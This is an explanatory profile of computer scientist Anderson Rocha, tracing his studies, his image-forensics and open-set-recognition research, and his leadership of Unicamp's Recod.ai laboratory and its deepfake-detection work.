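# Anderson Rocha: His Career from Student at Lavras and Unicamp to Head of the Recod.ai Laboratory

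## Where did Anderson Rocha study, and how did he join the Unicamp faculty?

Anderson de Rezende Rocha is a Brazilian computer scientist and full professor of artificial intelligence and digital forensics at the Institute of Computing of the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in the state of São Paulo. He also heads the institute's artificial intelligence laboratory, Recod.ai. He earned his first degree at the Federal University of Lavras, in the neighbouring state of Minas Gerais, and both graduate degrees at Unicamp. Unicamp hired him in 2009, the year he finished his doctorate.

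Digital forensics is the scientific examination of digital files, such as photographs or documents, to find out where they came from and whether anyone altered them. An examiner may want to know which camera took a picture, whether someone combined it from two others, or whether its pixels hide a message. Much of Rocha's work in this field relies on classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to assign new items to categories. To build one, a researcher might collect thousands of genuine photographs and thousands of forged ones, reduce each to a list of measurements, and have the program search for a rule that separates the two groups. The program then applies that rule to new photographs. If forgery does not change the measurements, more training will not help the program detect it.

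### Lavras and the master's degree

Most of the dates for Rocha's education come from Rocha himself. He gives them on his Unicamp profile page, *Anderson Rocha*, and in his entry in Lattes, the national database where Brazilian researchers keep their own CVs. FAPESP, the research funding agency of the state of São Paulo, drew on that entry for its own profile, *Anderson de Rezende Rocha*. The two profiles agree, but this is weak evidence that the dates are right because Rocha supplied them for both. FAPESP's scholarship records are a better check, and they are consistent with his dates.

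He studied computer science at Lavras from 2000 to 2003. Unicamp's *Publications*, a list of his early writings, includes two articles from his undergraduate work. One, from 2003, discusses ways of programming software agents to clean up dirt, a standard classroom problem. The other, written with Heitor Costa and Lucas Chaves, presents Camaleão ("chameleon"), a program for steganography, or hiding a message inside another file so that nobody suspects it is there.

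At Unicamp he worked on the reverse problem, steganalysis, which is the detection of hidden messages. He began the master's degree on 1 March 2004 with a FAPESP scholarship. Siome Goldenstein, who had a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, supervised both his master's degree and his later doctorate. Rocha defended his 89-page thesis, *Randomização Progressiva para Esteganálise* ("Progressive Randomization for Steganalysis"), on 17 February 2006, according to *MSc*, his Unicamp page on the degree. Progressive randomization became the subject of several papers and a patent application.

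### Progressive randomization

A greyscale picture typically stores the brightness of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, written in eight binary digits, or bits. Changing the last bit, called the least significant bit, alters the brightness by one step, such as from 142 to 143, which is too little for anyone to see. A sender can therefore hide a message in the picture by replacing the last bits of many pixels with the bits of the message.

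The statistics do change, though. Pixel values fall into pairs (142 with 143, 144 with 145, and so on), and overwriting the last bit can only switch a pixel to the other value in its pair. In an ordinary photograph, the two values in a pair seldom occur equally often. The bits of a message, especially an encrypted one, look random, with about half zeros and half ones, so writing them into the image brings the two counts closer together.

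Photographs differ a great deal to begin with, which makes it hard to detect a hidden message just by measuring how equal the counts are. Rocha and his supervisor therefore disturbed the picture further, in controlled amounts, and recorded how the statistics changed. Rocha and Goldenstein (2006) explained in *Progressive randomization for steganalysis* that each disturbance imitates a larger hidden message. A year later, Rocha and Goldenstein (2007) set out the procedure in detail in *PR*.

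The program first makes six altered copies of the picture. In the first copy, it replaces the last bits of a randomly chosen 1% of the pixels with random bits. In the others, it does the same to 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the pixels. About half of the replacements match the original bit, so even the strongest disturbance changes only about 37% of the pixels. All seven pictures, including the original, look identical.

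The program next marks eight overlapping square regions in each picture, because local peculiarities are lost in a total for the whole image. Rocha and Goldenstein chose the number eight by experiment. More regions would have produced more measurements than a classifier could easily learn from.

Two statistics describe each region. The chi-squared test compares the observed count of each pixel value with the count that perfectly random last bits would produce:

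χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The second statistic is a test of randomness by the cryptographer Ueli Maurer. It cuts the data into blocks, finds how far back each block last occurred, and averages the logarithms of those distances. The distances are longer in random data than in repetitive data. Computing the two statistics for eight regions of each of seven pictures gives 112 numbers, which go to a classifier.

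An invented example, which ignores chance fluctuations in real counts, shows why a picture with a hidden message responds differently to added randomness. Suppose a clean region has 300 pixels of value 142 and 180 of value 143. Random last bits would give 240 of each, so the pair adds 2 × 60²/240, or 30, to the chi-squared sum. Overwriting 75% of the last bits with random ones shrinks the gap between the counts from 120 to about 30, which reduces the pair's contribution to just under 2. If a message were already hidden in half of the region's pixels, the gap would start at about 60 and the contribution at 7.5, and the same overwriting would reduce the contribution to roughly 0.5. The drop is about 28 in the clean region but only 7 in the one with the message, because the message has already randomized many of its last bits. A classifier trained on many pictures of both kinds can use this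 difference to tell them apart.

Rocha tested the method for detecting hidden messages on 20,000 real photographs. In the thesis, he judged it better than comparable techniques. The conference paper from the same year uses the slightly more cautious wording "as well or better".

The 2007 paper gives more detailed results, but for a different task. Rocha and Goldenstein used the same measurements to sort pictures by type, because they had observed that outdoor photographs, indoor photographs, art and computer-generated images also respond differently to the disturbances. Their collection held 40,000 pictures. With two types at a time, the classifier distinguished photographs from art with 99.9% accuracy and indoor from outdoor scenes with 99.7%. With all four types, the best of three ways of combining classifiers averaged 82.6%. It correctly identified 99.9% of the outdoor photographs but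 only 57% of the computer-generated images, and misclassified 30% of the computer-generated images as art.

Rocha and Goldenstein themselves raised the possibility that the classifier had reached 99.9% accuracy by learning to recognise compression, since the types of picture came from different websites, which may compress their files differently. To test this, they assembled 2,000 new pictures, with at least 75 sources for each type and no more than seven pictures from any one source. Accuracy fell to between 36% and 46%, depending on the type, compared with 25% for guessing. They concluded that compression did not explain the results, and pointed out that accuracy rose with the number of training pictures. This is only partly convincing, because the second collection was both much smaller and more varied. The experiment cannot separate the effects of size and variety, so compression may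 still account for part of the original 99.9%.

Their test on fruit and vegetables was better controlled. They photographed 2,950 items at the local produce distribution centre with one camera, one compression level and a white background, and sorted the pictures into 15 kinds. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 80% depending on the kind, against about 7% for guessing, and differences in camera or file format can't explain that result.

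Unicamp applied for a patent on progressive randomization in 2006 (PI 0605994-5), with Rocha and Goldenstein as the inventors. The application's title covers analysis and reasoning in multimedia generally. *Progressive randomization* (Rocha and Goldenstein, 2010) later gave the method a similarly broad scope, presenting it as a way of describing images that is useful for forensics and sorting pictures as well as steganalysis.

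### The doctorate

Rocha's doctoral scholarship from FAPESP ran from 1 March 2006, the day after his master's period ended, to 28 February 2009. During the doctorate he spent a research period at the University of Colorado in Colorado Springs, and he later published with Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult of the group there.

Rocha's 199-page doctoral thesis, *Classifiers and machine learning techniques for image processing and computer vision* (2009), moves from forensics to classifiers in general. It begins with a survey of methods for detecting forged images and hidden messages, including legal and ethical issues such as criminals' use of digital images. Rocha found that most of the methods depended on the same two choices: which image features to measure and which classifier to use. The rest of the thesis deals with those choices.

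Many good classifiers are binary, so they can only decide between two categories. A common solution is to train one classifier for every pair of categories and let them vote, but the number of classifiers grows quickly, from six for four types of picture to 105 for fifteen kinds of fruit. Colour, texture, shape and silhouette all help to recognise an object, but they come in different units and sizes, and joining them into a single list of measurements takes a lot of adjustment. Rocha proposed combining features and classifiers through sets of binary decisions, so that a classifier could specialise in categories that are easily confused. He tried this on the automatic recognition of produce, which he and Goldenstein had earlier suggested for supermarket checkouts. He then looked for a more efficient way to choose among many categories using binary decisions.

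FAPESP also lists a postdoctoral period at Unicamp in 2009. It must have lasted less than a year, since Rocha received his doctorate and joined the faculty that same year. Apart from his stay in Colorado, he did all his research training at the institute that hired him.

### Which CAPES prize the thesis won

The thesis won two national awards in 2010. It came first in the thesis contest at SIBGRAPI, the Brazilian conference on graphics, patterns and images, according to Unicamp's *Awards and Distinctions Obtained by the Students of the Graduate Program*. The other award came from CAPES, the federal agency that evaluates and funds graduate education, but accounts of it differ. Unicamp's Institute of Computing credits Rocha, in its list of professors' awards, with the best doctoral thesis "at the CAPES Grand Prize for Thesis 2010". Rocha describes it on his own page as an award for the best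 Brazilian doctoral thesis in computer science.

These would be two different distinctions. Souza, Oliveira and colleagues (2012) describe the competition in *Prêmio Capes de Tese*. Each graduate programme entered one thesis a year. A committee for each of the 47 fields of knowledge that CAPES recognised then chose the best thesis in its field, which received the CAPES Thesis Prize, and could give up to two others an honourable mention. CAPES picked three of the winners for the Grand Prize, one for each broad group of fields. Computer science was grouped with engineering and the exact and earth sciences, so a Grand Prize there meant beating the winners in subjects such as physics and mathematics too. Unicamp's own newspaper distinguished the two prizes in 2009, when the university announced one Grand Prize and, separately, winners in five fields.

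Rocha almost certainly won the Thesis Prize in computer science, which is given for the best thesis in that field. A Grand Prize winner would have little reason to describe the honour as narrowly as "best thesis in computer science". The institute seems to have used the Grand Prize's name loosely for the whole competition. The Thesis Prize is still a considerable distinction. Souza and colleagues counted 1,531 theses entered by programmes across Brazil in the four editions from 2006 to 2009, and departments had already selected each thesis from among their own.

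The dates are consistent with this. The 2010 edition covered theses from 2009, and CAPES planned the ceremony for 15 December 2011, according to a notice about that year's theology winner from IHU (2011), an institute at a Brazilian Jesuit university. Both CAPES prizes came with postdoctoral grants under the rules reported by LNCC (2009), Brazil's national laboratory for scientific computing. By the time of the ceremony, Rocha had been on the Unicamp faculty for about two years.

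### From appointment to full professor

Unicamp has three main academic ranks. Rocha started in 2009 as a *professor doutor*, roughly an assistant professor, which is the normal entry rank for someone with a doctorate.

Promotion to the next rank, *professor associado*, requires the livre-docência, a post-doctoral qualification similar to the habilitation in German-speaking countries. The candidate submits a thesis or a body of work produced since the doctorate and faces an examining board, which also judges teaching. The qualification is meant to certify an independent scholar, beyond the ability to do supervised research that a doctorate certifies. Rocha obtained it in 2014, five years after his appointment.

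Rocha reached the top rank, *professor titular* (full professor), in 2022, thirteen years after joining the faculty. He had already been director of the Institute of Computing since 2019.

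## What research made him known, and with whom did he do it?

In 2009, Rocha and Goldenstein examined an image of a police record said to be Dilma Rousseff's, when she was a likely presidential candidate, and found that it was a forgery. Much of Rocha's research since then has also dealt with establishing whether a picture is genuine and where it came from.

### The forged police record

On 5 April 2009 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ran a three-page story linking Rousseff to a plan, never carried out, to kidnap a minister of Brazil's military dictatorship in 1969. Rousseff had belonged to the resistance in her youth and was then President Lula's chief of staff; she won the presidency the following year. Beside the story Folha printed what it described as her file from the Deops, the dictatorship's political police in São Paulo. The file labeled her a terrorist and a bank robber and was stamped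 "captured". Rousseff had told the reporter that she knew nothing of any such plan.

The image was already circulating online. Global Voices' 7 May 2009 account, *Brazil*, quotes a letter in which Rousseff traced it to a far-right website that had posted it the previous November. Folha published a correction on 25 April, though not on the front page. The communications researcher Jakson Ferreira de Alencar reproduces the wording in *A ditadura continuada*. Folha admitted two errors: it had received the image by e-mail, not from the police archive, and it had treated the record as authentic when it could neither confirm nor rule out its authenticity.

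Rousseff commissioned two expert reports, one from Unicamp's Institute of Computing and the other from Finatec, a foundation linked to the University of Brasília. Alencar writes in *A ditadura continuada* that the reports forced Folha to publish its correction, but in *A ficha não caiu!* (2010) he writes that Rousseff commissioned them because the correction was inadequate. The correction probably came first, because Global Voices mentioned no expert report in early May and Folha did not publish its article about the reports until 28 June.

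Goldenstein and Rocha had only a digital image, not a paper original. If it came from the archive, it had to be a scan of a typewritten card about forty years old. Such a scan would show small distortions in the letters, because typewriters do not print every letter identically and paper ages. Goldenstein and Rocha therefore compared the letters in the image with letters from genuine records of 1965 to 1970 in the São Paulo public archive. Silva and Rocha (2011), in *Análise forense de documentos digitais*, illustrate the comparison with samples of the letter "a". The genuine samples show the expected distortions but those from the Rousseff image do not, so someone had very probably inserted the text with image-editing software.

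In *CSI*, a 2010 textbook chapter, Rocha and Goldenstein also report that the forger took the photograph from another greyscale picture and spliced it into the document, and that the document as a whole did not come from a scanner. The Brasília report also concluded that the file was a digital fabrication, combining a photograph of analogue origin with digital text on a digital template.

The chapter describes the forgery as proved, while the 2011 article says "very probably" about the letters. Both wordings are defensible. The letters alone give only a probability, but the spliced photograph, the second report and Folha's admission about the e-mail make a genuine archive scan very unlikely, though none of this evidence identifies the forger.

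Folha played the reports down because the injured party had paid for them. That was a fair reason to want another opinion. Folha said it had invited its own experts, but Alencar found that it never named them or published any findings. On 5 July the newspaper's ombudsman, whose job is to criticise it in its own pages, called its explanations insufficient and repeated a proposal for an independent inquiry. Unicamp's campus newspaper later wrote that Folha had acknowledged the error (Unicamp, 2013). Folha had admitted two errors in April, but Alencar records no admission that the document was false.

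Goldenstein and Rocha turned the case into a conference paper, *High-profile forensic analysis of images* (2009), which they presented in London that December. In the abstract, they ask how an expert can convince a jury that someone has tampered with a picture, and propose statistical methods for doing so beyond reasonable doubt. In 2012, Rocha also helped to clear another Brazilian politician, who had been accused of paedophilia over pornographic images on the internet that were in fact montages.

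### Detecting mismatched light

By 2013 Rocha's group was trying to automate some of the work of detecting forged photographs of people. Their best-known detector from this period looks for composites, in which a forger has pasted a person from one photograph into another. It came out of the doctoral research of Tiago Carvalho, whom Rocha supervised with Hélio Pedrini, also of the Institute of Computing. The three described it in *Exposing Digital Image Forgeries by Illumination Color Classification* (2013), which they wrote with Christian Riess and Elli Angelopoulou of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany.

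Sunlight, shade and indoor lamps each tint whatever they fall on, but viewers seldom notice because cameras and the human eye partly compensate. When two people stand together, the light should usually tint their skin similarly. If a forger combines photographs of one person in the sun and another in the shade, the tints will differ, even if the forger has matched the brightness well.

The user first draws a box around each face. The program then divides the picture into small regions of similar colour and uses two methods to estimate the colour of the light falling on each. The first assumes that the colours in a region would average out to grey under white light, and that any departure from grey comes from the light source. The second uses a physical model of how surfaces reflect light, in which shiny spots have the colour of the source. Each method produces an illuminant map, a new picture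 in which every region has the estimated colour of its light.

The program then measures the texture and edges of the map within each face. It compares faces in pairs, so a picture of four people gives six comparisons. A classifier trained on genuine and composite photographs predicts whether the two faces could belong to the same scene, and the program marks the picture as a fake if even one pair is inconsistent. The program compares only faces because skin is roughly the same material from one person to the next, while a red shirt and a white wall would look different under any light.

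Carvalho and his co-authors tested the detector on 200 photographs, half of them composites, and reported a detection rate of 86%, where guessing would give 50%. On 50 pictures collected from the internet, the rate was 83%. The detector was a clear improvement on the group's earlier method, which inferred the positions of the light and the photographer from reflections in people's eyes and was right about 70% of the time on 120 pictures. The earlier method also fails when the eyes are too small or hidden.

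At these rates, the detector is better suited to screening images than to serving as evidence. Rocha proposed that an investigator could use it to filter a large set of pictures and then examine the most suspicious ones with other techniques. It needs at least two visible faces, and indoor scenes are difficult for it. Rocha told Unicamp's newspaper that a room may contain fifty different light sources, which he said was why people miss inconsistencies in lighting. Those sources can also light two faces differently in a genuine photograph.

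A careful forger can also try to evade detection. The *CSI* chapter already listed matching the lighting as a standard step in making a composite, and Silva and Rocha warned that forensic methods often become obsolete soon after an update to the editing tools.

Carvalho, Rocha and other colleagues soon improved on the lighting detector in *Illuminant-Based Transformed Spaces for Image Forensics* (2016), which takes more kinds of measurements from the same maps. Accuracy rose to 94% on the 200 photographs but was only 84% on the ones from the internet. By 2018 the group was applying deep learning to lighting inconsistencies, so that a neural network could learn which measurements were useful. Newer detectors, including one that Rocha co-authored in 2025, work without faces by checking the pixels of the whole picture for inconsistencies and marking the altered area.

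AI image generators have changed the problem more fundamentally because they can create people and the light on them together. A fake therefore need not contain the mismatched lighting that can reveal a composite of two photographs. Some of Rocha's recent papers deal with generated images. *FakeScope* (2025), for example, uses a large model that handles both pictures and text to detect these images and explain its conclusions.

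### Open set recognition

A detector trained on composites may not produce a useful result for a fully generated picture. Classifiers in general have this weakness, and it is the subject of Rocha's most influential theoretical work, *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), published in a leading computer vision journal. Walter Scheirer was the lead author, with Rocha, Archana Sapkota and Terrance Boult as co-authors. Rocha knew Scheirer and Boult from his doctoral stay in Colorado.

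Ordinary classification assumes a closed set, in which every item belongs to one of the categories in the training data. A program trained only on cats and dogs will label a picture of a horse "cat" or "dog", sometimes with great confidence. In open set recognition, the program must also be able to reject an item as unknown.

The authors wanted a way to state how open a given problem is. They proposed this measure:

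openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those the program has to recognise, the training classes are those it has examples of, and the testing classes are all those that appear in the test. Suppose a laboratory trains a program to recognise three kinds of forgery. If the test contains only those three, openness is 1 − √(6/6), or 0, and the problem is closed. If the test contains nine kinds, openness is 1 − √(6/12), or about 0.29. With 21 kinds, it is 1 − √(6/24), or 0.5.

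Researchers can use the measure to plot how a classifier's performance falls as unknown categories enter the test. It is crude because it counts categories but ignores how similar they are. Six new kinds of forgery that differ only slightly from the old ones give the same openness as six that share nothing with them.

The paper also explains why common classifiers do badly. Many of them treat each item as a point in space, with its measurements as coordinates, and separate two categories with a flat boundary. Everything on one side counts as a cat, however far it lies from any cat in the training data. The paper calls the danger of labelling items this far from known examples "open space risk", and argues that training should reduce this risk along with the number of mistakes on known examples. Its program, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, and an item has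 to fall between the two to count as a cat. The program then moves both boundaries to balance the risk of accepting items that aren't cats against the risk of rejecting real cats.

This helps only in part, because the slab between two parallel boundaries still extends without limit along its length. Rocha's group later tried other approaches. *Nearest neighbors distance ratio open-set classifier* (2017) describes a program that finds the training example closest to the new item, then the closest one from any other category, and divides the first distance by the second. If the threshold were, say, 0.7, distances of 2 and 8 would give a ratio of 0.25, and the program would assign the item to its nearest neighbour's category. Distances of 7 and 8 would give 0.875, and the program would reject the item. An item very far from all the training data is almost equally far from both neighbours, so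 its ratio approaches 1 and the program rejects it, even if it lies within the slab.

Many problems in forensics involve open sets. An examiner who asks whether a suspect's camera took a photograph cannot collect sample pictures from every other camera, and Rocha co-authored a paper on that problem in 2014. Forgeries are a harder case because people keep inventing new ways to make them. A program trained to detect the traces of five image generators may pass a picture from a sixth as genuine because it finds none of those traces. *Open-Set Deepfake Detection To Fight The Unknown* (2024), another of Rocha's papers, addresses this problem for deepfakes, which are images, video or voice recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

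A picture that the program rejects as unknown could be a fake or a genuine photograph from a new model of phone. Rejecting it lets the program refer it to an examiner instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

### DARPA and the history of an image

From 2016 to 2024 Rocha took part in two programmes of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. MediFor (Media Forensics) aimed to assess automatically whether an image or video had been manipulated. Its successor, SemaFor (Semantic Forensics), put more weight on meaning, such as whether a picture fits the text published with it. Rocha's Unicamp profile describes his part as media integrity analytics, in partnership with Purdue University in Indiana, which led the MediFor team that included Unicamp. Unicamp also worked on provenance analysis with the University of Notre Dame, another Indiana university, where Scheirer had by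 then moved. Provenance analysis reconstructs which earlier images were used to make an image, and in what order.

Provenance analysis grew out of image phylogeny, which Rocha had already developed in Campinas with Goldenstein and their colleague Zanoni Dias. They named it by analogy with the family trees of species. When a picture spreads online, people crop, shrink, brighten and resave it, and others then alter those copies. Image phylogeny aims to reconstruct the tree of which copy came from which, using only the copies themselves.

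Their method relies on many alterations being easier to make than to undo. To compare pictures A and B, the program adjusts A's size, colour and compression to match B as closely as it can, and measures the remaining difference. Then it tries to turn B into A. If B is a shrunken copy of A, the first attempt works well but the second does not, because enlarging B cannot restore the lost detail.

An invented example with three pictures shows how the tree emerges:

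| Transformation | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| A into B | 2 |
| B into C | 3 |
| A into C | 7 |
| C into B | 8 |
| B into A | 9 |
| C into A | 12 |

The program checks the links in order, starting with the smallest difference. It skips any link that would give a picture two parents or create a loop. Here it accepts A to B and then B to C, which completes the tree. A is the root because it has no parent.

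In 2014, Rocha and his co-authors extended the method to sets of pictures with several separate originals. In 2016, they extended it to pictures with more than one parent, such as a forged composite that takes its background from one photograph and a person from another.

The DARPA work added the problem of scale. Comparing every picture with every other in both directions takes 9,900 comparisons for a hundred pictures and about a trillion for a million. In *Provenance filtering for multimedia phylogeny* (2017), the Unicamp and Notre Dame researchers therefore first searched for a small number of likely relatives. Searching for pictures similar to the whole composite tends to find the photograph that supplied the background. The program then compares that photograph with the composite, isolates the area where they differ, and searches for that area alone, which can find the source of a small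 pasted object that the first search would miss. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) combined this filtering with building the family tree, and Rocha was still publishing on the subject in 2025.

If the original is missing, the root of the tree is only the earliest version in the collection. The tree also cannot identify who first posted a forgery, although Rocha suggested in 2013 that investigators could do so by combining the tree with internet providers' records.

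One of his papers also deals with meaning, as SemaFor does. *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation* (2022) tests whether the date and time attached to a photograph are plausible given what is visible in it. An unedited picture can still mislead if someone has changed its date.

### Collaborators and retinopathy screening

The CSAuthors bibliography lists at least 254 papers by Rocha between 2000 and 2025. Goldenstein, his former supervisor, worked with him on the early hidden-message research, the Rousseff case and image phylogeny. Scheirer has also worked with him over a long period, from the Colorado group through open set recognition to the DARPA work. According to the 2013 Unicamp course page, Scheirer taught a class in Rocha's forensics course while he was at Harvard. In the past decade Rocha has also published regularly with Alex Kot in Singapore and with Shiqi Wang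 and Haoliang Li in Hong Kong, mainly on manipulated images and on attempts to fool face recognition with a photograph or a mask.

Rocha did his medical research with a different group at Unicamp. He worked with Ramon Pires, Jacques Wainer, Sandra Avila and Eduardo Valle on screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness, but everyone with diabetes needs regular examinations, and many places have too few eye specialists. A program that analyzes photographs of the retina could identify which patients need to see a specialist. Rocha was presenting this work by July 2011, when he spoke at a Microsoft Research workshop whose programme FAPESP published.

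The group's first systems used a separate detector for each kind of damage, such as small haemorrhages or fatty deposits, and then combined the findings. This resembles what a doctor does, but it requires specialists to mark the damage in the training pictures, and the detectors' mistakes carry over into the final decision. *Beyond Lesion-Based Diabetic Retinopathy* (2017) dropped the detectors and trained a classifier directly on whether the patient needed a referral.

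In *A data-driven approach to referable diabetic retinopathy detection* (2019), Pires, Rocha and colleagues used a neural network for the same decision. They trained it on photographs from a public competition and tested it on Messidor-2, a separate French collection. Its area under the curve was 98.2%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen eye that needs referral higher than a randomly chosen eye that does not. Testing on a separate collection makes the result more convincing, since a program can learn the peculiarities of one set of cameras or clinics. A clinic cannot determine from this figure alone how many patients the program would miss, because that depends on the score at which the clinic decides to refer.

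## What is Recod.ai, and what has he done as its head?

Rocha co-founded Recod.ai, then called Recod (short for "Reasoning for Complex Data"), probably in 2009, the year he joined the faculty. At a ceremony in December 2025, he said that two equipment suppliers had been with the group from the beginning and that the partnership with them started in 2009. Jornal da Unicamp's report on the ceremony, *Abaporu, the 'data-devouring' cluster that makes history*, describes him as the only founder who stayed at the university but does not name the others. Goldenstein may be one of them, since he worked closely with Rocha in those years and Unicamp now lists him as a former professor of the institute.

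The laboratory had its present name by 2022, when the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP identified Rocha as head of Recod.ai. On his Unicamp page, Rocha says he has led the laboratory since 2014, the year of his livre-docência, but he is the only source for that date. He was still its coordinator in July 2026, according to Acácio (2026), in *O fim do jogo para as deepfakes?*, an interview for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also remains a full professor.

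In his workshop slides, *Disinformation Detection*, Rocha (2025) said the laboratory had about 350 collaborators worldwide. That presumably includes partners at other universities, so the group in Campinas is smaller. The 400 AI researchers he mentioned at the December ceremony are from the whole of Unicamp. The laboratory's faculty members work on much more than forensics. Marcelo Reis lists bioinformatics, health and language processing for marketing on his page, *Marcelo S. Reis*. Marcos Raimundo studies the long-term fairness of decisions made with machine learning, and ways to interpret and steer language models, according to his Unicamp page.

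### Who pays for the research

Public grants and company contracts pay for scholarships and computers. Rocha's page lists four large projects that are still running:

| Project | Funder | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horus | FAPESP | 2024–2029 | Detecting AI-generated and manipulated media |
| Viva Bem | Samsung | 2022–2031 | Health and well-being, including care based on data from wearable devices |
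| Shell-ML / Orogene | Shell Brasil | 2019–2029 | Making sense of production data from offshore oil fields |
| H.IAAC | Brazil's science ministry and Softex, a software industry body | 2020–2029 | Recognising human activity and behaviour |

H.IAAC, the Hub for Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Architectures, is much broader than Recod.ai's part in it. Its general aim is to build AI into phones and other mobile devices so that they can make more decisions without waiting for the user. Leandro Villas, another professor at the institute, coordinates the hub. When its laboratory opened in March 2023, the hub had received R$20 million and had more than 50 people at Unicamp, including 23 professors, according to Unicamp's *Instituto de Computação inaugurates a pioneering laboratory for Artificial Intelligence*. Reis coordinates one of the hub's research lines and also works on Viva Bem.

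The Shell project concerns Brazil's offshore pre-salt fields, where the oil lies beneath a thick layer of salt under the seabed. Rocha is also a collaborating professor in another Unicamp petroleum group, where he contributes to AI for seismic interpretation (working out underground structures from reflected sound waves), according to UNi4D's *Dr. Anderson Rocha*.

Shell has a legal reason to fund such research. Brazil's oil regulator, the ANP, puts a research and development clause in its contracts with oil companies. For the most productive fields, the clause generally requires the company to spend 1% of the field's gross revenue on research, and part of that must go to ANP-accredited universities and institutes. The company can choose which university to work with.

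Shell Brasil paid for Abaporu, the computing cluster that Rocha inaugurated on 5 December 2025, under this clause. The money came through Unicamp's petroleum research centre, Cepetro, for projects that combine AI with petroleum engineering. Scherm, Supermicro, Nvidia and Positivo jointly supplied the cluster, which has 28 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in modern AI. It is large for a university laboratory, though companies train their largest models on many thousands of GPUs. Jornal da Unicamp reports that its use has since widened to contracts with Samsung, the cosmetics company Natura and government agencies.

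Rocha named the cluster after a painting by Tarsila do Amaral whose title means "devourer of men", and said that his machine devours data. He also recalled that when he was a student at the institute and asked for a one-terabyte disk, his coordinator replied that they would never fill it.

### Director of the institute

Rocha directed the Institute of Computing from 2019 to 2023 while continuing to run the laboratory. His page describes this as a full elected term. The term had ended by March 2023, when the H.IAAC laboratory opened and Villas spoke as the institute's director.

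The Shell project, H.IAAC and Viva Bem all began during those four years. That is weak evidence of what Rocha achieved as director, since professors can win such projects without being director. Villas attributed H.IAAC to support from the university's rectorate, the Eldorado Institute (a private research organisation), the ministry, Softex and Motorola. Rocha's work as head of Recod.ai is much easier to trace, especially through Horus.

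### Horus

Horus is a project to detect what Rocha calls synthetic realities, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media and the false accounts people build from them. It runs from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2029. FAPESP's grant record, *Horus*, lists Rocha and Hélio Pedrini as principal investigators and 22 other researchers as associates. Several are long-standing collaborators, including Walter Scheirer, Sandra Avila, Haoliang Li and Shiqi Wang. The record doesn't include a budget.

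Five lines of basic research support the project. Two are open set recognition and self-supervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data. The other three cover measurements that remain reliable when conditions change, ways to analyse pictures, text and sound together, and ways to combine the results of several programs.

The researchers plan to apply these methods to fact-checking, identifying the author of a text or image, and detecting deepfakes and other synthetic media. They also plan to apply them to AI-based detection of phishing, forgery in scientific papers, attacks on biometric systems and child sexual abuse material.

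FAPESP's record lists 16 publications, which the agency collects automatically when a paper cites the grant number. Rocha co-authored 13 of them. They include a study that uses provenance analysis to find articles from paper mills, which are businesses that produce and sell fraudulent research papers, and another on tracing AI-generated images of protein tests to the program that made them. The count is a rough measure of output, since one of the 16 only introduces a journal's selection of conference papers, and another, on compressing stored fingerprints, is not closely related to the project's main aims.

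Journalists are already using some of the tools. In March 2026 the news agency AFP contacted Recod.ai through Witness, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, to check a video that appeared to show a bomb exploding in the Israeli port of Haifa. Mateus de Padua Vicente, whose doctorate on deepfakes is part of Horus, examined the video one frame at a time because the software handles only still images. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *IA contra fake news* (2026), a program called Pixel-Inconsistency marked irregularities in the smoke. The trail was too smooth, its lighting did not seem to match the position of the sun, and the picture blurred at the moment of the explosion. Vicente concluded that the video was probably fake, and his caution was sensible because compression can also blur a genuine video.

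In another case from Witness, Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, appeared to suggest in a video that he planned to outlaw Hezbollah. One of the laboratory's programs, which analyses the faces of well-known people, detected unnatural facial movements and a wristwatch that changed model. FakeScope, the image detector that also explains its conclusions, found distortions in a flag.

Rocha told the magazine that the laboratory had analysed about ten videos with Witness in the first months of 2026, compared with 20 in all of 2025. He thought such fakes were becoming more common. They probably are, but requests could also be rising because more journalists have heard of the service. Recod.ai has also helped the news site G1 and the fact-checking agency Lupa, and has lent its deepfake detector to the police forces of both houses of Brazil's Congress.

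A separate project, Aletheia, deals with false claims about health, especially vaccines. Brazil's national research council (CNPq) and health ministry fund it. The researchers collected about four million posts from 119 public Telegram channels and groups that promoted anti-vaccine and anti-science views between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the false claims into 17 categories and made the database available to other researchers. They plan to use the categories to train Portuguese-language detectors.

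### The detector reported in June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the magazine Superinteressante reported that Unicamp researchers had created a model that detects deepfakes made with techniques new to it. Juliana Vicentini, who wrote the article, *Pesquisadores da Unicamp criam modelo que detecta deepfakes inéditos*, is not an independent reporter on this subject. According to FAPESP's *Promoting Digital Media Trust against Mis/Disinformation*, she holds a 2026 science journalism grant under Rocha's supervision, and the grant's stated purpose is to promote Horus's results.

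The detector is almost certainly OSDFD (Open-Set DeepFake Detection), which Rocha discussed with Acácio two weeks later. It was not new, since *Open-Set Deepfake Detection* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) first described it in August 2024. Chenqi Kong and his co-authors did the work at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Rocha is the only one of the eight authors from Unicamp. OSDFD builds on a 2023 detector by Kong, Li and Wang, which predates Horus. Horus paid for part of the work on OSDFD, along with Aletheia and funders in China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

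When Kong and colleagues tested three older detectors on unfamiliar collections, the programs still recognised most genuine faces but classified many fakes as real. Genuine faces look much the same across collections, while fakes differ depending on how they were made. In designing their own detector, the researchers therefore tried to give it a wider variety of fakes to learn from without collecting more.

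They do this by blending forgery "styles" inside the neural network. The network turns each face into many internal measurements, and the mean and standard deviation of each measurement across the picture carry traces of the forgery method. During training, the program takes two fake faces made by different methods and gives the first a weighted average of both faces' statistics. For example, if a measurement has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the first face, and 20 and 4 on the second, an equal blend has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3. A spot that measured 12 on the first face, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 18. The result resembles a fake from a method that nobody has used. The program leaves genuine faces unblended, and the training pulls them into a tight cluster while pushing the fakes away from it.

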